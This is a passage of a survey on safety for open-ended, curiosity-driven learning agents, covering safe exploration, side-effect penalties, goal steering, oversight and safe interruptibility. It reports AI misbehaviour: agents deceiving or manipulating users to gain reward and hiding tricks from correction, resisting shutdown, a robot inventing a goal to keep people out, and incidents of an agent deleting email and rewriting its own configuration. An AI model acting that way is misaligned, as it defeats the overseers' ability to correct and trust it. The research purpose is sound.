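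Their agent stayed safe throughout training on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that applied the limit only to the average prediction exceeded it in both tasks. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around an obstacle made of tyres, starting from data from real drives. Over three runs, the car stayed within its limit on collisions, while the version using the average prediction did worse on that measure.

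Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a cautious policy to fall back on, which designers can train in a simulator or from existing data. Before each action the agent adds up

cost so far + worst-case cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy

and hands over to the cautious policy if the sum reaches the budget. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, it may take an action whose worst-case future cost is 3, but not one whose worst-case future cost is 7. (Costs further in the future count for less.) The arrangement resembles Mentee's deference to a mentor, except that a predicted cost triggers it.

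The agent plans inside its learned model, where it earns the task reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. An imagined run ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives only the reward that policy could be relied on to earn from that point. This encourages the agent to find routes that are better and still safe. It stayed within its safety limits in all five tasks where researchers had trained the cautious policy on slightly wrong physics. On a real race car, it earned roughly twice the cautious policy's reward over five runs and stayed within the limit throughout.

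The agents in these two studies had a task to do. The agent in *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to pure curiosity. It first explores only to seek out uncertainty, using policies it can show to be safe, and turns to a task afterwards. On the pendulum and the cart, it incurred no safety penalties in ten episodes of exploration. A curious agent without the safety limit broke the constraints, as did a version that relied on its average prediction. The safe agent's caution lowered its score on the later task.

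They then tried three harder tasks in which a simulated robot navigated by camera and rarely received reward. The agent broke its constraint once, but that count excludes the first 200,000 steps, in which it gathered data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. This phase made up less than 5 per cent of the data, and As and colleagues compare it to practice in a controlled setting. However, a physical robot could do a great deal of damage in 200,000 steps.

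| Study | What the agent starts with | Test | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignola and colleagues | Rough model and safe policies | Pendulum and cart, simulated | None |
| Vignola and colleagues | Recorded drives | Real race car | None |
| Wendl and colleagues | Cautious policy | Five simulated tasks | None |
| Wendl and colleagues | Cautious policy from a simulator | Real race car | None |
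| As and colleagues | Safe policies | Pendulum and cart, simulated | None |
| As and colleagues | 200,000 unpenalised steps | Three simulated camera tasks | One |

For agents that explore without any reward, the clearest theoretical result is *SWEET*, the method that Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) set out in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*. The agent starts with a safe baseline policy and deviates from it at random on a few steps. If it acts at random with probability 0.01 on each of two steps, this can add at most 0.02 to a cost that never exceeds 1. Once its model is accurate enough, it may follow any policy for which

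predicted cost + bound on the prediction's error ≤ limit − 0.02

With a limit of 0.10, a policy with a predicted cost of 0.05 and an error bound of 0.02 is acceptable, while one with a predicted cost of 0.03 and an error bound of 0.06 isn't. The agent picks the acceptable policy with the largest error bound, because it has the most to learn from that one. Huang, Yang and Liang prove that, with high probability, the agent never exceeds the limit while exploring. Afterwards it can plan for any reward people give it, and it needs at most a constant factor more data than an agent with no limit.

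### What the guarantees rest on

In the main simulated tests by Wendl and colleagues, each measured cost is an average over 128 runs, so a single run could have gone over budget even where the results show no violations. The three experimental studies also come from overlapping teams centred on ETH Zurich and use closely related tasks.

All of these guarantees need prior knowledge, because an agent that knows nothing can't tell which first step is safe. Huang, Yang and Liang call it impossible for an agent that starts with no information to reliably avoid violations, and both ETH papers that discuss the point describe safe exploration without assumptions as ill-posed. In practice, someone has to supply either a safe policy or a model of roughly the right form with a bound on the model's error.

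The starting point also matters, because Vignola and colleagues' agent finds the best policy only among those it can reach from there by a continuous path of safe ones. A robot facing a ditch could safely stay back or jump well clear, but any shorter jump lands in the ditch. If it starts by staying back, it may never discover the long jump. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) shows a similar tradeoff in small grid worlds. An explorer that ignored safety acted greedily and got stuck. One that required complete certainty stayed safe but did not move east, where the exploration bonuses were much higher. A slightly less strict version did move east.

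Finally, these methods work in episodes, and someone has to put the robot back at the start after each one. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both list learning without resets as an open problem. Open-ended learning is meant to run without resets, with the agent living among the results of its earlier actions.

### Penalties on side effects

A cost function has to say what counts as harm. Side-effect penalties try to avoid this by charging the agent for disturbing the world in general. One version uses reachability. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines the reachability R(x; s) of a state s from a state x as the best achievable average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the journey takes. With γ = 1, this is simply the chance of ever getting there. The penalty averages the losses over all states s:

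average of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(now; s))

Suppose a jar can be closed, open or broken. If the robot does nothing, it can still bring about all three states. If it breaks the jar, it can no longer bring about two of them, so the penalty is ⅔. Opening the jar carries no penalty because the robot can screw the lid back on. If each new state earns 1 point for novelty and the penalty has weight w, breaking the jar earns 1 − ⅔w. The robot leaves the jar intact only if w is above 1.5, but it may open the jar at any weight.

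*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with a baseline of doing nothing at that step, so the robot is penalized once for each effect and not at all for staying still. If the baseline were the starting state, the penalty would include changes that other people made. If it were a world in which the robot had never acted, the penalty would count the same broken jar repeatedly.

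Attainable utility preservation, which Turner developed, measures the change in what the agent could achieve on a range of auxiliary goals:

average over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the best total the agent could then get on goal i. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner found that even randomly generated ones made agents act conservatively while still completing their task, first in small grid worlds and later in more complex environments based on Conway's *Game of Life*, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die.

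Turner's agents had a task, which gave them a reason to accept some penalty for causing change. A purely curious agent has only its curiosity reward to offset that penalty. Doing nothing incurs no penalty but soon earns no curiosity reward, so the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on how the two are weighted.

The conflict with empowerment is more direct. Suppose the robot can achieve three of ten auxiliary goals, each worth 1, and the key to a storeroom would let it achieve eight. Picking up the key incurs a penalty of 0.5 under Turner's measure, which counts gains as well as losses, and none under relative reachability, because the robot loses no options. If the key also adds 1 bit of empowerment at every step from then on, and γ is 0.9, it is worth 10 points in total. The robot incurs the penalty only once, so the penalty's weight would have to exceed 20 to stop it from picking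 up the key. At that weight, an action that changed whether it could achieve just one of the ten goals would lose it 2 points, and the robot would explore very little.

A penalty on losses alone avoids this clash because it ignores gains, so it also does nothing to restrain an agent that is gaining control. Designers can use it if they worry mainly about damage, such as broken jars. Restraining power-seeking requires a penalty on both gains and losses, even though this works against the agent's reward.

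No published experiment appears to have combined relative reachability or attainable utility preservation with an exploration bonus. The closest is *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which penalised a robot for the force of its impacts, in simulation and on real hardware. The robot also received a curiosity reward for errors in predicting that penalty, but only when the penalty was above zero. This reward was meant partly to offset the penalty, so that the robot wouldn't avoid touching things altogether. The experiment shows one way to balance curiosity against a known hazard, but the designers chose in advance to penalise force.

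### Hazards nobody listed

The main objection to limits on actions is that someone has to name the hazards before the agent explores. As and colleagues assume that the cost function is known, and SWEET receives it at the start. *Guardian* (2025) uses a stricter limit, a fixed rule that marks each action in each state as permitted or forbidden. All of these would handle the skull in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because people already know that it kills the player. Turner gives an example of a hazard that was not named in advance, in which a robot crossing a room kicks a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to penalise that.

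Hazards that designers didn't foresee are a bigger problem for curious agents than for others. An agent with a task mostly stays near the route to its goal, and designers can think through what lies along it. A curious agent gets the most reward where things are least familiar to it, and designers often haven't considered those places either. A limit on listed hazards may even push the agent towards unlisted ones, since those are the novel places it is still allowed to visit. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

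One option is to learn the cost function, but this requires examples of harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses unsupervised exploration to produce them, deliberately selecting behaviour that violates the constraints. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real robot it would cause the harm that the cost function is meant to prevent. A learned cost function also has to generalise, and it will be least reliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent needs it most. Adding the model's uncertainty to the estimated cost would help, but it would also keep the agent out of many harmless places.

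People can supply the examples instead. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), people's preferences influenced which skills simulated robots taught themselves. In most environments the skills matched those preferences, for instance by avoiding marked hazards in a room. A single number sets how strongly the preferences influence learning, and making it negative led to skills that people didn't want. People can only judge what they see and understand, so this method is better suited to hazards that designers forgot to list than to hazards nobody would recognise.

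An agent can also ask for help when it is in trouble. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise states the agent can't get out of by itself. The agent uses it to check its current state, so people don't have to watch constantly. Because the check happens only after the agent has reached a state, it can help a robot stuck in a corner but can't prevent a robot from breaking something.

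Restricting the agent to reversible actions requires the least foresight, because designers don't have to list the hazards in advance. *Learning to Undo* (2025) has the agent keep estimating whether it can get back from each action within a set number of steps, and adds a rollback that undoes missteps. Earlier methods used one fixed threshold for every situation, which the paper criticises as too blunt. Like restarting an episode, a rollback can't take back a sent email. The estimate also misses any effect that the agent's description of the world leaves out. If a robot frightens a child and then returns to its starting place, it will treat the action as undone if it can't measure the child's fear. The restriction also rules out many useful actions, such as cutting wood or cooking an egg, because they are irreversible.

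The reply with the most experimental support is to explore in simulation first. Wendl and colleagues' race car got its cautious policy from a simulator, and that policy kept real training within the limit. Their theory allows for a gap between the simulator and reality, provided that designers can bound it. The bound can cover tyres that grip less than expected or motors that respond late, but not something the simulator leaves out. For example, a household robot trained for years in a simulated kitchen without a cat won't have learned to avoid one asleep on the floor.

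## Can people steer which goals the agent invents?

People can influence which goals an agent practises, either by telling it in general terms what they want or by scoring the goals and skills it comes up with. In small simulated tests, this has led agents to learn more of what people cared about. Someone still has to specify what people want, and usually nothing prevents the agent from doing harm while pursuing an approved goal.

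### From a purpose to a goal

The most detailed account of how people could steer the goals an agent invents is *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*.

One approach divides a robot's learning into two phases. In the intrinsic phase, the robot explores without a task. In the extrinsic phase, it attempts randomly selected tasks that a user might set in the same environment. Its average score shows how much of its learning was useful.

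A curious robot in a laboratory with a few objects will probably learn most of what anyone could ask of it, but a house offers far more to learn. A robot that has 60 hours to explore and needs 10 hours to master each skill will master none if it divides its time evenly among 60 skills. If it knew its user cared about only six of them, it could master all six. Baldassarre and colleagues also warn that a robot guided by curiosity alone might search someone's bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room.

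One proposal is to give the robot a purpose, which is a description of what designers or users want from it that doesn't depend on any particular environment. An example is "fruit sorted into different containers." The robot needs its own internal version of the purpose, called a desire. A desire that the designer builds in is called a need, such as keeping the battery charged, and one that the robot learns from a user is called a mission. Curiosity remains as one more need, so the robot has to divide its time between curiosity and its other desires.

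In each environment, the robot turns its desire into goals. In one kitchen, the goal might be apples in a pot and pears on a plate. In another, it might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case.

A utility function scores each situation by how well it meets the purpose. For the purpose "one to three fruits in a container", the utility could be 1 for one, two or three fruits and 0 otherwise. A mission's utilities come from the user's purpose. Negative utilities can mark situations to avoid, such as a broken plate.

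The framework's central condition is that the purpose and the desire must pick out the same physical states in every environment:

states that satisfy the purpose = states that satisfy the desire

Baldassarre and colleagues call this triangular alignment, because the person and the robot sense the world differently and their aims have to correspond to the same state of it. A partial match may still make the robot useful, and they suggest researchers could develop ways to measure the overlap.

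### How fruit sorting can go wrong

The robot may learn the wrong desire. Suppose a user wants each kind of fruit in its own bowl and teaches the robot by saying "well done" whenever it gets this right. Her kitchen has a red apple, a green pear and two bowls. The fruit can go in the bowls in four ways, and she praises the two that separate the apple from the pear. Sorting by kind and sorting by colour both fit her praise perfectly, so the robot could conclude that she wants either one.

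The next kitchen has a red apple, a green apple, a green pear and two bowls, which allows eight arrangements. Two of them put the apples together and the pear in the other bowl, and two put the green fruit together and the red apple in the other bowl. No arrangement does both. If the robot learned to sort by colour, the purpose and the desire, which matched completely in the first kitchen, now have no arrangement in common. The robot's desire hasn't changed, and no test with the fruit in the first kitchen could have revealed the mistake. Baldassarre and colleagues call this the purpose-desire alignment problem.

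A robot with the right desire can still choose the wrong goal in a particular place. This is called the grounding problem. The robot might mistake a wax apple for a real one or treat the sink as a container. It would then record a success, because it judges the result by its own observations. Grounding also includes finding out how to satisfy the desire. If the pears are in the next room, the robot may have to learn to open a door before it can sort the fruit.

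Finally, the robot has to choose between desires, a problem called arbitration. In an example from Baldassarre and colleagues, charging has a utility of 1 minus the battery level. If sorted fruit is worth 1, both desires have equal priority and the robot always pursues whichever is worth more, it will keep sorting until its battery is flat, because charging is worth only 0.95 even at 5 per cent battery. If the designer doubles the priority of charging, the robot leaves the fruit to charge whenever its battery falls below half.

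Finding the right priority for safety is harder. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest raising that priority around children or animals. They also describe a strict hierarchy, in which the robot must fully satisfy a desire such as not hurting people before any other desire affects its behaviour. This would stop an interesting discovery from outweighing an injury. But a robot that can never be certain its next movement is harmless might do nothing.

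The framework also allows a robot to create its own missions as steps towards its other desires. A robot that people keep interrupting might acquire a desire to keep them out of the kitchen. The alignment condition can't detect this directly, because no person has a matching purpose to compare it with. People would need a separate purpose that the mission violates, such as keeping every room open to its occupants.

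These definitions describe what an aligned robot would be like and where to look for mistakes, but they don't give a method for building one.

### An arm with a purpose

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) describes a system based on the framework and tests it on a simulated robot arm. The arm stood on a table with two boxes and three cubes, one red, one green and one blue. A user could state a purpose aloud, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". Software turned the speech into text, a vision program listed the objects on the table, and a language model chose the ones relevant to the purpose.

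The system then made the arm start near a relevant object and rewarded it for exploring according to

reward = ⅓ × disagreement + ⅓ × near + ⅓ × lifted

The first term is the disagreement among an ensemble of models that predict what will happen next. "Near" is 1 when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of the chosen object and 0 otherwise. "Lifted" is 1 when that object is at least 5 centimetres above its starting height.

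The arm drew its practice goals from images stored in its memory. More time near the blue cube put more images of that cube into the memory, so the purpose steered which goals the arm set itself by steering its exploration, without anyone having to write a list of goals.

Cartoni and colleagues tested the arm on 24 goals, each presented as an image. Six were arm postures, and the other 18 involved reaching, pushing or placing the blue or green cube, nine for each colour. They trained one version with a purpose about blue objects and another with a purpose about green ones. They compared these with two systems that explored without a purpose: LEXA, which they had built on, and their reconstruction of ALAN, whose code wasn't available.

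The arms with a purpose did much better on goals involving the relevant cube. They learned to pick it up and place it in a box, which neither of the other systems had begun to learn. They also got better at pushing it, though pushing wasn't part of the reward, but they did somewhat worse on goals involving the other cube. All the systems did about equally well on postures, except the reconstruction of ALAN, which did slightly worse.

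The test was small, with three training runs for each condition and nine for LEXA. Cartoni and colleagues don't report separate tests of the starting position, the reward for nearness and the reward for lifting, so it isn't clear which mattered most. Some of the improvement in picking and placing probably came from the reward for lifting, which is an ordinary extrinsic reward for part of that skill. The language model's task was also easy, because the purpose named the colour of the object. A purpose like "help me get ready for guests" would better test whether the model can interpret what people want, because it would have to work out which objects matter.

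The purpose also only influenced the arm's attention and did not rule out any action. Suppose the disagreement is 0.1 for the familiar blue cube and 0.9 for the unfamiliar red one. Holding up the blue cube earns (0.1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.7 per step, while playing with the red one earns 0.9 / 3 = 0.3. The arm will prefer the blue cube, but it still earns some reward for pushing the red one, even off the table. If the red cube were so surprising that its disagreement reached 3, playing with it would earn 1 per step and the arm would prefer it. If the red cube were someone's glass, this reward would not protect it, and the designers would need a separate limit on harm.

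### Asking a language model what is interesting

Some researchers steer agents by using a language model as a general guide to which goals are worth pursuing, without asking anyone to specify a purpose.

Selecting goals by learning progress removes impossible and already mastered goals, but it leaves many that are learnable and pointless. A robot arm that has learned to push a block 10 centimetres can still improve at pushing it 11 centimetres, then 12. If the arm has two useful goals and 98 trivial variations, and is improving equally at all of them, it will spend only 2 per cent of its practice on the useful goals. A filter that removed 90 of the variations would raise the useful goals' share to 20 per cent.

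*OMNI* (2023), short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness", proposes such a filter. The method uses learning progress to find tasks that the agent can learn, then uses a language model to pick the interesting ones. Nobody has managed to put interestingness into a formula, so the method relies on what language models have learned about it from human writing. In simulated worlds, agents that chose their tasks this way learned more than those that chose at random or by learning progress alone.

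*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to agents in environments that a language model writes as code. The model first proposes a new task after seeing a few related earlier ones, because the whole archive is too long for it to read. The system then finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the model judges whether the new one is different enough to be interesting. The paper compares this to a researcher who has an idea and then checks the literature. Checking the task afterwards is useful partly because language models are often better at evaluating something than at producing something good.

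Both methods assume that language models share people's sense of what is interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* notes that nobody had tested this assumption by directly comparing the goals that models and people choose over time. It found differences, but in a simple, controlled task that may not reflect how well a model can judge richer tasks. The paper also warns that if language models choose the questions in automated science, research could drift away from what people want to know.

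Interest is also a poor guide to safety. In *OMNI-EPIC*, the model looks for tasks that are, for example, novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. Picking a neighbour's lock is at least novel and surprising. A model might reject this task as not worthwhile, but only if it considered harm without being specifically told to. Designers could easily add that instruction, but the filter would then depend on how well the model judges harm.

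### Scoring the skills an agent discovers

Other methods steer skills instead of goals. In skill discovery, an agent learns different behaviours without being given a task, usually because it earns reward for making them easy to tell apart. A simulated animal might learn to run forwards, run backwards and roll over. Falling over in an unusual way also counts as a new skill, so researchers have looked for ways to favour the skills people would want.

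*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) uses a short program to steer which skills the agent discovers. A person states a requirement in words, and a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as a language model) writes the program, which returns 1 when the agent meets the requirement and a number α when it doesn't. The system multiplies the reward for discovering skills by this score. If α were 0.1, a flip that failed the requirement would earn 0.5 points instead of 5.

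The researchers tried this on two simulated robots. They wanted the first, HalfCheetah, which runs on two legs in a two-dimensional world, not to flip over. From the description of the robot's state, the foundation model picked out the angle of the front tip and wrote a rule that counted anything above 1.57 radians (90 degrees) as a flip. The robot learned not to flip over, while one trained with METRA, an existing skill-discovery method, flipped often. The second robot had four legs and was supposed to stay out of the south. The foundation model correctly chose the north-south coordinate and set the boundary at zero.

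A person can read such a rule and check it before training begins, which is much harder with a neural network. But each of these requirements depended on one number that the robot already measured, and there is no such number for "Don't frighten the cat." The score also only lowers the reward for flipping, so the robot may flip many times before it learns to avoid it.

People's preferences can supply the score when nobody can write a rule. In the usual method, a person watches pairs of short clips and says which she prefers, and a neural network learns a score for each clip that predicts her choices:

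probability of preferring A to B = eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ)

where A and B in the exponents are the two clips' scores. If they score 2 and 1, she should prefer the first about 73 per cent of the time. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, the 2025 work in which simulated robots learned to avoid marked hazards, combines people's preferences with the reward for discovering different skills.

If people's preferences count for too little, the agent ignores them, but if they count for too much, it may learn slight variations on the one behaviour people liked best and no longer discover much.

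Demonstrations could play the same role. A network can learn to distinguish recordings of wanted and unwanted behaviour, then score new skills by which group they resemble. This is easiest for behaviour that people can safely demonstrate.

### Built-in kindness

Designers could try to give an agent a motive that leads it to choose good goals, instead of steering its goals one at a time. In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, Hewson (2024) proposes kindness, which he defines as an intrinsic motivation to maximise another individual's reward.

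Hewson considers language models trained with both intrinsic rewards and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people approve of. He argues that this feedback mainly shapes the model's outward behavior, while intrinsic rewards shape what it is trying to do. A model trained on both approval and empowerment might therefore learn to look selfless while it seeks power. A kind motive would remove this conflict by giving the model its own reason to do what people approve of.

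The model can't observe another person's reward, so Hewson uses the model's own reward function as an estimate. In his algorithm, the model answers a message and then predicts the person's reply. A program swaps the names in the conversation, so the person's reply appears to come from the model. The reward function scores that reply, and the model learns from the score. If the predicted reply to one answer is grateful and scores 0.9, and the predicted reply to another is bitter and scores 0.2, the model learns to give the first answer.

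Rewarding an agent for a person's empowerment makes it protect her options even when she would rather use them up. Kindness could avoid this, because a person's reward would include her freedom along with everything else she cares about. This depends on a good estimate of her reward, and Hewson's estimate is crude. He acknowledges that the model would assume others want what it wants, which is far from true. He also thinks that training on human feedback probably makes the model worse at taking another person's perspective. The method considers only the person in the conversation, so it doesn't deal with requests to be unkind to someone else.

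Another difficulty is that human feedback teaches the reward function to judge an assistant's messages, but the algorithm applies it to the person's messages. The model would therefore learn to make people write like a good assistant. An angry complaint about a landlord might score badly, even if helping someone to make it was the kindest thing to do, while a cheerful reply to the model's flattery might score well. Hewson reports no experiment, so it isn't known how a model trained this way would behave.

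### Rewards that the user adjusts

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made a broader proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on things the agents can measure in the world. A user would guide which measurements count. If she asked an agent to improve her fitness, for example, its reward might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. She could also say how satisfied she was, and a neural network would use that feedback to adjust the reward.

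This resembles the purpose framework, since the user states a broad aim and the agent works out the specific goals. Silver and Sutton also see it as an advantage for safety. An agent with a fixed reward for making paperclips would keep making them whatever the consequences, but an adjustable reward could change when people showed concern. They argue that people could often correct a bad reward step by step, though they don't claim this would guarantee perfect alignment.

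Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent rewarded in this way would learn to pursue the reward by any means that worked, including deceiving or manipulating the user. For instance, shaking a step counter produces the same reading as a walk. Asking the user whether she is satisfied doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can raise her reported satisfaction by misleading or pressuring her.

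Designers normally deal with such tricks by noticing them and changing the reward. Byrnes accepts that this works for weak agents but argues that it will eventually fail, because a sufficiently capable agent would gain by hiding its tricks or preventing the change.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how capable the agent is. Engineers already improve reward functions through the kind of step-by-step correction Silver and Sutton propose, and it is reasonable wherever people can see the mistakes and undo the damage. Byrnes is right that the proposal doesn't explain what would make an agent care about the user's fitness instead of the readings. The simulated customer-service agent that began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings is already a mild example of the problem he describes. The same objection applies to a robot that learns its mission from the words "well done",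 if it finds an easier way to hear them than sorting the fruit.

### Does steering only move the problem?

All these methods require someone to express what people want. In the purpose framework, a user writes a sentence that the robot has to interpret. *OMNI* relies on what a language model has learned from human writing, and preference learning relies on a sample of people's choices. Each can be wrong in the same ways as a reward function. For example, the robot that sorted by colour misunderstood its user, just as an agent with a badly written reward might.

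Moving the problem to the goal generator does have advantages. A single purpose can apply in many places. An engineer who rewards a robot arm for putting apples in the left-hand pot has to write a new reward for a kitchen with bananas and a basket, whereas "fruit sorted into different containers" covers both if the robot can tell what those words refer to in each setting. People can also sometimes inspect a goal before the agent pursues it. LMA3, the agent in the text-only kitchen, described its goals in words, so a person or a program could have removed "waste food" before the agent practised it. A goal stored as an image is harder to inspect, because it may not be clear which part of the image the agent will try to reproduce.

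Filters still let some bad goals through. If a list had about 9,000 goals, as LMA3's did, and 1 per cent were harmful, a filter that caught 95 per cent of the harmful ones would miss four or five. That might be acceptable in a text game but not for a robot that handles knives. The number could rise if the generator were rewarded for every goal that passed, because training would then favour harmful goals that the filter wrongly accepts. Designers can avoid this by not training the generator on the filter's decisions. The generator would then keep proposing goals that the filter rejects, which wastes computation but is safer.

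Approving a goal also doesn't settle how the agent may reach it. Baldassarre and colleagues note that utility functions usually value states, while reward functions can also value the actions that lead to them. A robot could empty someone's bag to use as a second container and still sort the fruit perfectly. The designer could add a purpose about leaving personal belongings alone, but would have to foresee the problem first. Steering goals therefore complements limits on the agent's actions but can't replace them.

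How much steering helps also depends on how broad the purpose is. "Put the apples in the left-hand bowl" is close to an ordinary task, so the robot has little to misunderstand but also little to discover. "Be useful in the kitchen" lets it learn skills that nobody thought to request, but leaves almost everything to its interpretation. A broad purpose is easier to justify where mistakes do little harm, as with plastic fruit in a simulator, than where the robot works near a child.

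## Can people still oversee and correct such an agent?

People can watch an agent that sets its own goals, and can usually stop it. But engineers normally check a machine by testing it on its task before release, which works less well for an agent that may adopt new goals after the test, learn skills nobody asked for, and produce more goals than anyone can review. Researchers have proposed many ways to oversee such agents, but have tested few of these methods on agents that keep learning.

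### Why a safety test goes out of date

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, describe the problem from the point of view of an observer. An open-ended system keeps producing things that are harder to predict for an observer who stopped learning at time t. An observer who keeps watching predicts them better. Let R(A) be the harm that the observer, knowing what she knows at time t, expects from product A. A safety certificate fails if

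R(A₁) ≤ ε but R(A₂) > ε

where A₁ is something the system produces soon after the test, A₂ is something it produces later, and ε is the most risk that people will accept.

Suppose engineers accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury per week from a household robot. In January it practises stacking plates, at a risk of 1 in 10,000, and passes their safety test. In March it starts practising with pans of hot oil, which raises the risk to 1 in 200, above the engineers' limit. The January test was accurate, but the robot didn't yet have this goal when it was tested. By the same definition, an overseer who keeps watching the robot gets better at predicting it, though not necessarily fast enough to prevent an accident.

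Reviewing every goal would take a long time. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 75 hours to read the roughly 9,000 goal descriptions that LMA3 collected in its text-only kitchen. An agent can also use a skill for goals other than the one that prompted it. For example, a robot that learns to open doors to fetch fruit can open the front door.

Sheth and colleagues cite two incidents with OpenClaw, an open-source language-model agent, as early signs of such problems. In one, a user had told the agent to ask before acting, but the software lost that instruction when it compressed the agent's full working memory. The agent began deleting the user's email, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither account suggests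 that the agent was rewarding itself for curiosity, so these incidents are evidence about long-running agents in general.

### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that creativity and control pull against each other in any system meant to keep innovating. They distinguish three things that ordinary training tries to keep close together:

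- The ideal objective is what the designers want, such as a useful robot that harms nobody.
- The explicit incentive is what the algorithm rewards, such as learning progress.
- The agent's incentives are what the trained agent ends up pursuing, such as handling anything that rattles.

In ordinary training, the explicit incentive nearly always translates the ideal objective directly, but in open-ended learning it is often only a guess about what will eventually produce the desired result. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended system to someone regulating an economy rather than designing a product.

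Their main example is biological evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. They argue that much of what people value, including justice and intellectual life, comes from departing from what evolution favoured. It may therefore be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives they were trained on, which most safety research tries to prevent. However, people approve of evolution's result because they judge it by their own values, and a designer who had wanted only offspring would consider birth control a failure.

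Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it may also spread better ways to make weapons. The other controls what scientists study and share, and may never develop the technology. Experience with living things is mixed too. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

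Ecoffet and colleagues suggest experiments that could replace such analogies. Researchers could run an open-ended system for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random events. If copies of a household robot learned similar skills, engineers could learn something about the rest by testing one. Otherwise, they would need to test each robot. In another experiment, an agent would try to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever crashing into a wall. The researchers make few confident recommendations because so little research existed.

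### Oversight measures and their evidence

Sheth and colleagues list seven risks of open-ended AI. Its behaviour is unpredictable, hard to steer and liable to drift from human values. People can't easily reproduce or explain its results. It may use a lot of computation for little return, and it may produce new things faster than society can absorb them. Finally, designers have to trade speed, novelty and safety against one another.

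A reviewer who can check 100 goals a day has three options when an agent proposes 1,000. She can slow the agent down to 100, let 900 through unchecked, or allow only variations on approved goals, which she can check in groups of ten. The first option reduces speed, the second safety, and the third novelty. Sheth and colleagues call this conflict structural and claim that improving any two of the three necessarily worsens the third. They don't prove this. The conflict is real for a given set of tools, but a better checking tool could improve all three at once.

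They describe their proposed measures as research directions, not complete solutions. The evidence for them varies widely.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People select or steer what the system produces | People have guided the evolution of pictures online, but this was not a safety test |
| Limits on exploration | Small simulations and a real race car, for hazards that designers had listed |
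| Written principles that a language model applies | Tests on language models, not on open-ended learning |
| Rewards that adapt to changing feedback | Tests mainly on systems with a fixed task |
| Cheap monitors that pass doubtful cases to better ones | Sheth and colleagues cite no test on an open-ended agent |
| An overseer that learns alongside the agent | Sheth and colleagues cite no test |
| A cap on how complex or novel each new product may be | Sheth and colleagues cite no test |

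Layers of monitors would save the most work. If an automatic monitor flagged 5 per cent of 9,000 goals for human review, a person could read those 450 in under four hours. But the monitor would have to recognise danger in goals unlike any it had seen. A monitor that keeps learning might do this better, although people would then have to oversee a second changing system.

People could also try to oversee the agent by looking at its internal workings. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that methods for interpreting neural networks often need manual analysis and are suited to particular network designs. An agent that changed its own design could make these methods useless.

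*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues for building open-ended systems but accepts that they become more dangerous when they act immediately on what they discover and keep learning in the real world. It suggests borrowing safe exploration and side-effect penalties from reinforcement learning. Those methods have the best experimental support of any in this area, but they restrict what the agent does without showing people what it has learned.

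### Would a curious agent let people stop it?

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes a set of small test environments, explains that even an agent with an ordinary reward may get more reward by preventing its own shutdown, or by causing it if the agent expects to lose reward by staying on. Designers want an agent that does neither.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formally defines safe interruptibility. Even after people have interrupted an agent many times, it should still learn to behave as if nobody will interrupt it again.

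"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If each trip takes as long as sorting, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes in is the more important job and the person only meant to keep the robot dry.

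Orseau and Armstrong first change how the interruption works. Instead of altering the robot's surroundings, the interruption temporarily replaces the robot's choice of action. In state s, the robot takes action a with probability

θ × I(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a | s)

where π is the robot's own policy and π_INT is the policy it follows when interrupted, such as standing still. I(s) is how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, from 0 to 1, and θ limits the chance that the interruption takes effect.

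The learning rule matters as well. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves its estimate of an action's value towards

reward + γ × value of the best next action

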